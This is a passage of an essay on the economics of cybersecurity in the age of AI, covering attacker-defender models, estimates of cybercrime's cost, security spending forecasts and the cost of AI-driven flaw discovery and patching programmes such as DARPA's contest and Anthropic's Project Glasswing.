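Gordon and Loeb allow for one attempt, which fits a criminal who gives up after a locked door. An automated attacker can keep trying for as long as the attempts pay. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, write the attacker's side as simple accounting. Attacking a defended target stops paying once the chance that the defence works exceeds

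*1 − (cost of an attack ÷ benefit of a successful attack)*

If an attack costs $10,000 and a success brings in $1 million, the defence must stop 99% of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, it must stop 99.9%. This result assumes little more than that the attacker wants money, so it is among the findings in this literature most likely to hold when tested on real data.

Ebel and Mitra extend the Gordon–Loeb model to include an adaptive attacker. The company sets its defences first. The attacker sees them and chooses how many independent attempts to make, each at the same cost. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. Ebel and Mitra find that the company's best policy is one of three: spend enough to make even one attempt unprofitable, an amount they call the price of deterrence; spend less and accept some attacks; or spend nothing.

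Suppose the company in the first table faces an attacker who would gain $1 million from a breach and pays $10,000 per attempt (both figures are invented). With no extra defence, the attacker makes about 8 attempts and gets in 98% of the time. If the company follows Gordon and Loeb and spends $532,000, each attempt has a 6.3% chance of success, but the attacker responds by making about 29 attempts and still gets in 85% of the time. The attacker stays away only when the company spends $3.9 million, more than seven times the Gordon–Loeb budget.

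| Attacker's cost per attempt | Price of deterrence | Company's best budget |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.9m | $1.9m |
| $10,000 | $3.9m | $3.9m |
| $5,000 | $7.9m | $7.9m |
| $1,000 | $39.9m | $0 |

As attempts get cheaper, the best defence budget rises towards the full $10 million loss. When the price falls to roughly $4,000 per attempt, the best budget drops to almost nothing, because deterring the attacker now costs more than the breach and a partial defence only makes the attacker try more often.

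I wouldn't expect this collapse in real data, at least not so sharply.

This result depends on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed. Real defenders learn from failed attempts, and the next attempt can't use a weakness they have already fixed. The other findings, that a persistent attacker justifies more spending than a one-off attacker and that strengthening a partial defence can increase the number of attempts before reducing it, need weaker assumptions. None of this applies to a government that wants a rival's secrets at almost any price.

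### When both sides spend more

AI may make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides invest more. Earlier writers often gave the offence–defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as $3 of attack to overcome $1 of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio can change with the amount invested. A wall along half a border does little because attackers can walk round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its usefulness.

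"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" finds the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. When investment is low, growth favours the attacker because it helps them find gaps in the defender's coverage. Growth favours the defender once investment is high enough that they start to run out of gaps to close. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

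Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
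| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

As both sides' tools improve, this program becomes more dangerous until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. The calculation assumes that the defender keeps pace with the attacker and repairs flaws at once. Murphy and Stone (2025) stress in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that slow-patching organisations fail to do this. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of flaws, although every software update can add new ones.

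Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show how much depends on that last assumption. They consider an AI system whose defenders test it in rounds, repair what they find and never undo a repair. If the number of possible attacks is finite and each has some minimum chance of discovery per round, the defenders eventually block them all. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, about 1,150 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that all are blocked. But if the system keeps accepting longer inputs, new attacks keep becoming possible. The defenders can then eventually block any particular attack but always have others left to block.

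Garfinkel and Dafoe's mechanism should still hold with better data, because the attacker needs only one gap and the defender must close them all. Their models can't show where the turning point lies, which is an empirical question. They also doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, so it isn't a general law that defenders win in the end.

### Deter, prevent or repair

A defender can also limit the damage after a break-in. Majumdar and Chavan separate two kinds of spending that Gordon and Loeb combine: finding flaws before an attacker does, and repairing the system faster once an attacker is inside. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender pays for both, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If the attacker finds one before the defender does, the loss grows with the time the defender takes to repair the system.

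The attacker gives up when

*discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity ÷ cost of searching*

Either kind of defence can therefore discourage an attack. Faster repair works because an attacker who expects to be thrown out within minutes has less reason to break in. If AI doubles the attacker's search productivity, the right-hand side doubles, and the defender must double the product on the left to keep the attacker away.

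In their main example both rates start at 1, the right-hand side is 4, and the defender loses 8 units for each unit of time that the attacker has access. When one more unit of discovery costs 1.5 and one more unit of repair costs 2, their formulas give these results:

| Policy | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Chance of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
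| Deter all attacks | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |
| Accept some attacks | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 1.40 | 1.63 | **3.03** |

Deterrence is affordable here and better than buying nothing, but the defender does better still by tolerating a one-in-three chance of compromise and ending any compromise quickly. With these starting values, deterrence becomes the best policy if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. Buying nothing is best only if a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair at least 6.

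Majumdar and Chavan also vary the attacker's costs in a setting with cheaper defences. When searching costs the attacker an eighth as much as usual, the defender should put all its extra money into repair. Its average time under compromise is then 0.30 and its total cost 4.10, compared with 0.79 and 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery.

These numbers are illustrative, as Majumdar and Chavan state, and the units correspond to no currency. The preference for repair also depends on losses accumulating over time. They do when a hospital's systems are down, so faster repair reduces the loss, but once a thief has finished copying model weights, repair recovers nothing. Spending on prevention should therefore be worth much more against such thefts than this model suggests. The broader finding, that a defender may sensibly stop short of deterrence, holds whenever the last part of deterrence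 costs more than the loss it would prevent.

### Defences that raise the attacker's return on AI

In the models so far, attackers respond by trying harder. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds a second response, in which attackers use AI to make the defender's AI less effective. For example, if a company relies on software that detects suspicious behaviour, attackers can use AI to find behaviour that the software misses. This use of AI gains them nothing against a company without such software, so defensive AI can raise the attacker's return on AI.

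Bono's formula for the chance of a breach is

*q = q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]*

where *q₀* is the chance before either side uses AI, *h* is the boost that AI gives to attacks, *d* is the defender's investment in AI, *s* is the breadth of the information it works from, and δ is how effective that investment remains. As the attacker invests, *h* rises and δ falls. The table uses invented values: *q₀* is 50%, *s* is 1, and the attacker's AI doubles *h* from 1 to 2 and halves δ from 1 to 0.5.

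| Defender's AI investment | Breach chance if the attacker has no AI | Breach chance if the attacker has AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 24 points |
| 3 | 20% | 44% | 24 points |
| 9 | 9% | 27% | 18 points |
| 30 | 3% | 11% | 8 points |

A moderate amount of defensive AI makes the attacker's AI more valuable, and a large amount makes it less valuable again. The chance of a breach still falls with each step down the third column, so this is not an argument against defensive AI. But a company will overestimate the benefit if it measures its new defences against last year's attackers. Raising defensive AI from 0 to 3 appears to reduce the chance of a breach from 50% to 20%, but the chance is 44% once the attacker adopts AI too.

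Bono uses no data, and the size of the effect depends entirely on how fast attackers can erode a defence. Security teams could measure that speed by tracking a detection tool's success rate in the months after deployment. Some erosion seems very likely, since criminals adapted to spam filters and antivirus software long before they had AI.

Bono's main result concerns organisations with many entry points, such as email, cloud accounts and laptops. If a fixed team of analysts divides its attention among them and treats each separately, ten entry points give the attacker ten times the relative advantage of one. If a warning at any entry point fully informs the defence of all the others, adding entry points does not increase the attacker's advantage. Such complete sharing is an ideal, but the result suggests that connecting existing tools may sometimes be worth more than buying another.

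Bono extends the argument to many organisations, though without deriving it formally. A company that improves its own defences may only send the attacker to another company, so companies as a group can spend too much on private protection. They also spend too little on sharing warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. Researchers could test the first claim directly by checking whether attacks on comparable companies rise after one of them strengthens its defences. If they do, adding up what each company saves would overstate what the spending saves society.

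## How much does AI add to the world's cybersecurity bill?

To estimate what AI adds to the world's cybersecurity costs, an analyst needs to know what cybercrime and the defences against it cost now, and by what percentage AI changes that total. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the current cost in a March 2026 report published by GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and left the percentage to later research. Their baseline is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They wanted it partly to help AI companies decide when a model needs extra safeguards, but it is also the best-documented starting point for estimating the cost of defence.

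### Where the trillion-dollar figures come from

Lukosiute and colleagues at GovAI compared 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Other organisations had published seven of the estimates, and the researchers calculated the other 20 from crime reports, victim surveys, cryptocurrency payments and similar data.

For any one type of crime, the calculation should be

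*yearly cost = average loss per victim × number of people or firms at risk × share of them victimised in a year*

Some of the largest figures leave out the likelihood of an attack. In 2018 RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what companies would lose if attacks on all their exposed assets succeeded, regardless of how likely that is. The second treats every asset as exposed, which RAND acknowledges includes even a cornfield. For the third, RAND took the share of revenue that companies lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applied it to whole industries, although incident databases mostly record unusually expensive ones. A loss of $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of the world's annual output. RAND never meant these totals as measures of actual yearly losses, and in the burden formula they are closer to *L* than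 to *p × L*.

Other large figures come from companies that sell protection. The security firm eSentire put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024, or roughly 9% of world output, but it published no method, so nobody can check the figure. Large damage figures bring vendors publicity and make their products look cheap by comparison, though a commercial motive doesn't make a figure wrong. Insurers also repeat such figures. *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Munich Re, which sells cyber insurance, warned of a $14 trillion cost by 2028, citing the data company Statista.

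Crime reports, by contrast, understate losses, because most victims never file one. Americans and some others reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. If losses elsewhere are proportional to the size of the economy (the world's is 3.8 times that of the United States), the global total is $631 billion if victims report 10% of losses and about $70 billion if they report 90%. The true share is probably much closer to 10%, but people with larger losses are more likely to report them, so multiplying the reported losses by ten may exaggerate the total.

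### Rebuilding the $500 billion baseline

Lukosiute and colleagues preferred surveys that ask a random sample of people or firms whether they have been victims. They used a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses for losses to organisations. The table follows their calculation.

| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that had a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 43% of businesses |
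| Share of those that suffered any harm | 16% | 6.9% of businesses |
| Average cost of the worst incident | £8,260 | £568 per business, or about $726 |
| Allowance for the year's other incidents | × 3 | $2,178 per business |
| UK businesses with employees | × 1.4 million | $3.0bn |
| Allowance for the public sector | × 1.8 | $5.5bn |
| UK economy to world economy | × 32 | $176bn |

Lukosiute and colleagues round the result up to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is the least certain input. The survey recorded the cost of each firm's worst incident, and firms that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst incident cost anything, the world total would be $59 billion. If all 20 were equally bad, it would be $1.2 trillion. The researchers chose 3 because the worst incident probably accounts for much of the damage, and they acknowledge that this is a judgement.

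The public-sector factor is probably too high. It is based on government spending, which equals about 44% of the British economy, but much of that spending is pensions and benefits that the government passes on. The survey's cost figure for large companies may be too low. Fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees gave cost data, and one very large victim among them could have raised the average. The British government itself warns against scaling up the survey's cost figures.

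For losses to individuals, the baseline relies on a 2020 survey by Breen and colleagues of about 10,000 American adults, which asked about six types of crime. The average loss was $49 per adult. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that, and only about 1% of respondents reported losing money to it, so more than three-quarters of the estimate depends on the answers of roughly 100 people. Lukosiute and colleagues then calculate

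*world loss = $49 × 1.25 ÷ coverage × 267 million × 3.8*

The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 267 million is the number of American adults, and coverage is the share of all cybercrime against individuals that the six types represent. Their table lists coverage as 14%, but the formula beside the result uses 30%. The loss is $207 billion at 30% coverage and $444 billion at 14%. The result in the table is $240 billion, which matches neither, and the final estimate uses $200 billion.

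The paper gives conflicting figures for the 2024 share. One passage describes it as similar to 30%, while another describes a fall from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024. If the share did fall because investment scams and other crimes outside the survey had grown, 14% is the right input for a 2024 total.

| Component | As published | Recalculated with 30% coverage | Recalculated with 14% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
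| Losses to organisations | $200bn | $176bn | $176bn |
| Losses to individuals | $200bn | $207bn | $444bn |
| Defence spending | $100bn | $100bn | $100bn |
| Total | $500bn | $483bn | $720bn |

Lukosiute and colleagues separately checked their fraud figures by estimating what criminals earn from scam compounds, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. Multiplying 370,000 to 500,000 workers by the monthly quotas that escapees describe gives $111–300 billion a year. They think this is too high, since workers may rarely meet their quotas, and guess the real figure is between $35 billion and $111 billion. Compounds are only one source of fraud, so this estimate is consistent with either coverage figure.

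The defence component has the least evidence behind it. Three market research firms put world spending on security products and services in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint. Some of that money pays security firms to clean up after attacks, a cost already included in the losses to organisations. The researchers halved the figure to avoid counting this cost twice, though they had no data on the true split.

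Half is probably too low. Software Strategies Blog, a trade blog by Louis Columbus, breaks down forecasts from the research firm Gartner. Software and network equipment made up about 61% of Gartner's total for 2024. These are defence costs, because companies mostly pay for them whether or not they are attacked. The market totals also leave out the salaries of companies' own security staff. Columbus infers from data from Forrester, another research firm, that staff account for about 29% of a typical security budget. If purchases make up the rest, salaries would have come to nearly $80 billion in 2024. Adding salaries to software and equipment gives a defence cost of about $200 billion, twice the published component.

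The market data also make the bottom of the confidence interval look too low. All the money buyers paid security firms in 2024 went on defence or response, so the total is very unlikely to have been below $155 billion. The top of the interval is harder to test, but hundreds of billions of dollars a year is much better supported than the trillions in vendors' publicity.

### Why the market forecasts disagree

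Two more recent forecasts of cybersecurity spending in 2026 differ by about $60 billion. The research firm IDC forecasts $308 billion (Perini and Soltysik, 2026, *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026*). Gartner's September 2026 forecast is $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog.

| Firm | Forecast for 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $247.5bn | Security software, services and network security equipment |
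| IDC | $308bn | 38 technology markets, including other security hardware |
| Omdia | $315bn | About one-third technology and two-thirds services, including services sold through partners |

The firms agree that spending is growing by about 12–14% this year, so they don't seem to disagree much about demand, but they define the market differently. About half of the gap between Gartner and IDC is in the United States, where IDC counts $150 billion and Gartner $119.5 billion. IDC and Omdia have similar totals but may not count the same things. Omdia counts $111 billion more in services than Gartner does, and about $47 billion less in technology. Futurum's *Cybersecurity Market to Reach $521B by 2031; Buyer Budget Growth Slows* (2026) gives a still larger figure, $335.8 billion, for 2025.

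Gartner's and IDC's estimates differ by $60 billion, about twice the growth Gartner expects in the whole market in 2026. Anyone who compares one firm's figure for last year with another's for this year could therefore mistake the difference between their estimates for a surge in spending.

### Looking for AI in the spending

Nobody has measured how much of this money is the extra cost of AI-related threats. Several published figures could be mistaken for that amount, and the largest is more than 80 times the smallest.

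| Figure | Amount | Why it is not the incremental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on products that protect AI systems, 2026 | about $2.8bn | It leaves out extra defence against attackers who use AI |
| Rise in Gartner's forecast for 2026 since July 2025 | $7.5bn | It includes every other reason for revising the forecast |
| All growth in security spending in 2026 | about $30bn | Spending was already growing |
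| Security products with AI built in, 2026 | $49bn | They mostly replace older products |
| Doubling the security spending of every organisation | $238bn | It extends advice meant for some companies to all of them |

Gartner (2026) gives the smallest figure, for its narrowest category: it expects companies to spend almost $4.8 billion on securing their AI systems in 2027, up 68.7% from 2026. IDC puts 2027 spending on "securing AI" at $58.3 billion, about 12 times as much. Its figure appears on a page that advertises conference sponsorships to security companies and doesn't define "securing AI". IDC probably includes security tools that use AI as well as tools that protect AI.

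Revisions to Gartner's forecast of 2026 security spending give a rough indication of how much its analysts' expectations have changed since before the strongest hacking models appeared. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast $240 billion. Two months later, its update *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) raised this to $244 billion. The June 2026 figure was $248.9 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $248.9B security forecast makes securing AI the only segment accelerating* (2026), and by September it had fallen to $247.5 billion. During this period, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted who could use it. The total rise of about 3% suggests that Mythos had not yet changed budgets much. Many companies set their budgets a year ahead, so the effect may come later.

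Bain & Company, a management consultancy, argues that security budgets should rise far more. Most companies in its 2025 survey planned to increase security spending by about 10% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than seven years. Bain says many will need to spend up to twice as much as they do now, or more. It bases this estimate on its experience with large clients, who may well have hired it because their defences were weak. Bain also sells cybersecurity advice and offers it at the end of the article.

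Break-even analysis is one way to test Bain's advice to double security spending. In 2026, buyers will spend about $238 billion in Gartner's market, excluding consumer software. If they all doubled that, the extra spending would exceed the $200 billion that the GovAI baseline gives for losses to organisations. If doubling the spending halved losses, it would pay for itself only if losses would otherwise reach about $477 billion a year, or 2.4 times the baseline. AI could conceivably raise losses that far, and the baseline leaves out indirect costs such as lost sales. Bain also makes its claim about many companies, not all. A water company with decades-old control systems could easily need to double its spending, but the figures don't support doubling as a rule for everyone.

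Few security chiefs expect large budget increases. Average budget growth fell from 8% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, according to *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025). In Forrester's survey for 2027, summarised by Software Strategies Blog, 60% of security decision-makers expected an increase of at least 5%, but only 16% expected more than 10%.

The market Gartner tracks grew by about 10% in the year those budgets grew by 4%. Salaries can't explain the whole difference. Even if salaries made up 29% of the budgets and didn't rise at all, the rest would have grown by less than 6%. The budget survey and the market forecast probably cover different buyers.

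### Why growth is a poor measure

Security spending grows for many reasons that have little to do with AI-enabled attacks. Perini and Soltysik mention AI-driven threats, but also regulation, geopolitical tension and the move to cloud computing. Gartner, for example, expects spending on firewalls to rise by 16% in 2026. Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast* reports Gartner's reasons, which are that AI data centres need high-end firewalls, makers are passing on the higher price of memory chips, and some buyers will soon start replacing equipment to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. The data centres are an effect of AI, but their owners would need firewalls even if no attacker used AI.

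Much of the spending on AI also replaces other security spending. Gartner expects products and services with AI built in to grow from about 20% of security spending in 2026 to 57% in 2030, but its analysts state that this category "is not additive spending and will not change security spending". For example, a company whose antivirus supplier adds an AI feature to the next version may pay the same as before.

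Market figures leave out some of the added cost. If AI finds more flaws and a hospital's technicians spend their weekends installing updates, the hospital pays overtime and shuts down some systems for a few hours, but no security vendor records a sale. The vendor forecasts also omit the cost of running AI models inside a security team, which Forrester counts as part of the budget.

Better tools can reduce spending while the threat grows, as in the Gordon–Loeb model. Spending can therefore rise, stay flat or fall as the threat increases, and the difference appears in losses.

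It is also hard to tell how much AI adds to losses. Losses reported to the FBI reached $21 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to Bain. Applying the same multipliers as before (10 for unreported losses and 3.8 for the rest of the world) raises the global estimate from $631 billion to about $798 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime costs due to AI would add $100 billion a year to their baseline. Reported losses rose by more than 20% in the past year, but nobody knows how much of the rise AI caused, how much came from better reporting and how much would have happened anyway.

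They recommend looking for AI's effect in individual types of crime instead. Researchers would track signs such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in hiring by fraud gangs. A panel of experts would then estimate how much AI had added to the damage from each type. If, to use invented figures, the panel decided that AI had raised losses from fraud by 10% for individuals and 5% for organisations, the recalculated baseline would put AI's addition at about $30 billion a year assuming 30% survey coverage, or $53 billion assuming 14%. Even if the panel's percentages were exactly right, errors in the baseline would make the total wrong. The total would also cover only the extra damage, so the panel would have to estimate extra defence spending separately.

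### What insurance prices suggest

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so their prices should indicate how much damage AI is doing. Their forecasts of the market's size are less informative. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts worldwide premiums for cyber insurance at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and about $28 billion in 2030, which implies growth of about 13% a year. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027, and reports growth of 5% a year since 2022. At 5% a year, premiums would reach only about $20 billion in 2030. Insurance Journal's *Forrester* (2025) reports a forecast of 15% growth for 2026 and quotes an analyst who saw "a lot of capacity that is chasing risk".

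That spare capacity matters because total premiums depend on both the amount of cover insurers sell and its price, and the price has been falling. S&P Global quotes a broker who calls the claims landscape "relatively benign", at least in Britain. Swiss Re says AI-related claims remain limited. *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that Swiss Re thinks AI is amplifying familiar kinds of loss rather than creating new ones.

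Falling prices are fair evidence that AI had not greatly increased insured losses by the middle of 2026. They are weaker evidence about what comes next. Competition can push prices below the real cost of the risk for a while, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that sustained underpricing could end in sharp price increases, as it did in 2021. Insurers also see only a small share of losses. Premiums of $15 billion are less than 8% of the $200 billion baseline for organisations' losses, so most victims must be paying most of their own losses.

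Even if AI does push these premiums up, an analyst should add only the part that covers insurers' administration and profit to the world's defence costs. Insurers pay out the rest in claims for damage that the baseline already includes. For a single hospital, though, the whole premium is a defence cost.

### Who pays

Cybersecurity spending is concentrated in rich countries. Perini and Soltysik estimate that the United States spends $150 billion of the $308 billion total and Western Europe spends $69 billion, which leaves less than 30% for everyone else. The United States has about 26% of the world economy but nearly half of the security spending, or about 2.7 times as much per dollar of output as the rest of the world. This is probably both because Americans face more attacks and because other countries are less well protected.

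This also weakens the assumption that losses are proportional to the size of the economy. If losses to individuals were proportional to security spending instead, the multiplier for scaling US losses to the world would be about 2 instead of 3.8, and the $207 billion estimate would fall to about $112 billion. If poorly protected countries lose more per dollar of output, the estimate should be higher.

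In the GovAI baseline, individuals lose at least as much as all organisations together, but consumer security software accounts for only $9 billion of Gartner's $247.5 billion total. Banks and email providers also protect their customers, and recover the cost through prices and fees. Dollar figures leave out some of the worst harm. The United Nations estimates that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be held in scam compounds. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that AI could reduce demand for their forced labour by replacing it, or increase demand by making each worker more profitable.

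AI may widen the security gap between large and small companies. Surnow reports that only about 50 organisations could use Mythos in the first two months after its release, and that the later expansion to about 200 still favoured large multinationals whose services many others depend on. Those organisations could use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, while most potential victims could not. Anthropic had a reason to restrict access, since the model could also help attackers, but the restriction left smaller firms to rely on weaker tools or on fixes from their suppliers.

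Opening up access to the model would help small firms less than it might seem, because they would still have to pay to run it and hire people who understood its results. A large bank can spread the cost of a security team over millions of customers, whereas a dental practice needs many of the same skills to protect a few computers. Attackers looking for large payments have traditionally preferred rich targets. If AI makes each attack cheaper, smaller payments become worth pursuing, and stronger defences at large firms may push attackers towards small ones.

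Foreign firms may also be unable to buy the best American defensive tools at any price. Surnow writes that the White House tried to bar them from using Mythos. She expects attackers who want large payments to turn increasingly to wealthy companies abroad, while in the United States small firms suffer most.

The firms with the best access, and the companies that sell security, should do relatively well. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies rose in the months after Anthropic announced its access programme. Farming and mining firms may also be less affected, because they hold less personal data and depend less on networks. In other industries, victims can shift some of their costs to customers by raising prices, or to workers by laying them off.

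The world total could therefore fall even as many people end up worse off. If AI cut large companies' yearly losses by $20 billion and raised those of small firms and clinics by $15 billion, the total would fall by $5 billion. But some clinics could close, because a loss that is minor for a bank can be more than a clinic can absorb.

Surnow suggests that AI companies, or third parties they trust, could scan the networks of small and foreign firms without giving those firms direct access to the model. One security team could then serve many customers, which would reduce the cost to each. The firms would still have to pay someone to fix the problems the scans found.

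## What does it cost to find and fix software flaws before attackers use them?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. Someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch, test it, and install it on every machine that runs the program:

*cost of removing a flaw = finding + confirming + patching + testing + (machines × cost of installing on one machine)*

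The first four costs arise once, however many people use the program, while the last recurs on every machine. AI has made finding flaws much cheaper and can draft patches quickly, but it has helped far less with confirming flaws and with testing and installing patches. To roughly price the human work, we assume that skilled labour costs $100 an hour, or about $200,000 a year.

### What $152 buys

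The best-known unit cost comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams entered the final in August 2025 with systems that searched open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) and patched the flaws they found without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in well-known projects. Carney reports in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them.

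The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

But a team could complete a task without repairing a flaw. It could succeed by triggering a flaw, patching it, correctly assessing a report about it, or submitting several of these as a bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes on only 72 distinct flaws. Dividing the same total by the 54 flaws the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 per flaw. That overstates the cost to a single user, because seven teams were duplicating one another's work. But a system that produced all 54 patches with a seventh of the money would still have cost about $950 per patch, six times the advertised figure.

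AI models accounted for only $82,000 of the spending, or 23%, and computing for the rest. The total leaves out the years of work spent building the systems, the $8.5 million in prizes, and any time the software's maintainers spent checking the results. The comparison with bounties is also loose because a bounty hunter may search for weeks in a product with nothing to find, whereas the contestants knew that the organisers had planted flaws.

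Carney's slides give the contest's success rates as 77% of flaws found and 61% patched, while DARPA's later page gives 86% and 68%. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* describes 54 flaws found across 63 challenges, and dividing the same counts by 63 instead of 70 produces the higher percentages. DARPA describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, but that share was 43 out of 54, or 80%.

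### Ten thousand flaws and a queue

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model and $100 million in usage credits so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. If they had used every credit by then, the model would have cost about $10,000 per flaw, and they probably spent less.

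Companies that own the code can quickly fix flaws found by AI models. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Business customers of a separate Anthropic security tool, which uses a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them, and the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May 2026 was as follows.

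| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows aren't exact subsets of one another, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Still, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, and that projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders needed to judge its claims.

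By September the 90-day explanation was less convincing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings of all severities, of which about 2,500 had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check that the two figures differ. The higher figure is 1.6% of the findings and about 17% of those reported. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, had counted 97 fixes in May. By the higher count, maintainers fixed 324 flaws over the summer, while Anthropic's list of findings grew by more than 3,000.

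The cost of confirming a flaw depends mostly on how many reports are false. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours, or $400, to check a report. If 90% of reports are real, as Anthropic found among the serious flaws that people had assessed, the cost is about $440 per confirmed flaw. Garrity recounts that five findings from Mythos yielded only one confirmed vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. At that rate, the cost is $2,000 per confirmed flaw.

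Checking all 26,153 findings would cost about $10.5 million at $400 each. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but doesn't say how much of that is work and how much is waiting. If 90% of the findings are real, patching them would cost about $19 million if each took one day of work, or $188 million if each took ten. These sums are comparable with the $100 million in credits, so a lack of money alone can't explain the queue. The work needs people who already know the program, and a project may have only a handful. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

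Sending engineers along with bug reports seems to help. In the first week of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, staff from the security firm Trail of Bits checked findings before passing them on and worked on the patches with maintainers. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reports that 19 of 51 issues were fixed that week. A single week across 19 projects is weak evidence, and people tend to fix the easy problems first. Anthropic has since reached a similar view and plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

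Prioritizing flaws may be worth as much as fixing more of them. Of the findings that Garrity could compare, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, rated 91.5% as high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. CyberScoop (2026) reports a VulnCheck analysis in which flaws found by AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others disclosed in the first half of 2026. A patch reduces expected loss only if someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw, so the number of flaws fixed is a poor measure of the benefit.

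### PHP2Shell, priced in stages

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 an outside audit found signs of a problem in how it handles running out of memory. The volunteers and contractors who maintain PHP tried several fixes, but they feared releasing a wrong one and were busy with other work. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, later blamed a "structural failure" in its decision-making and resources, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

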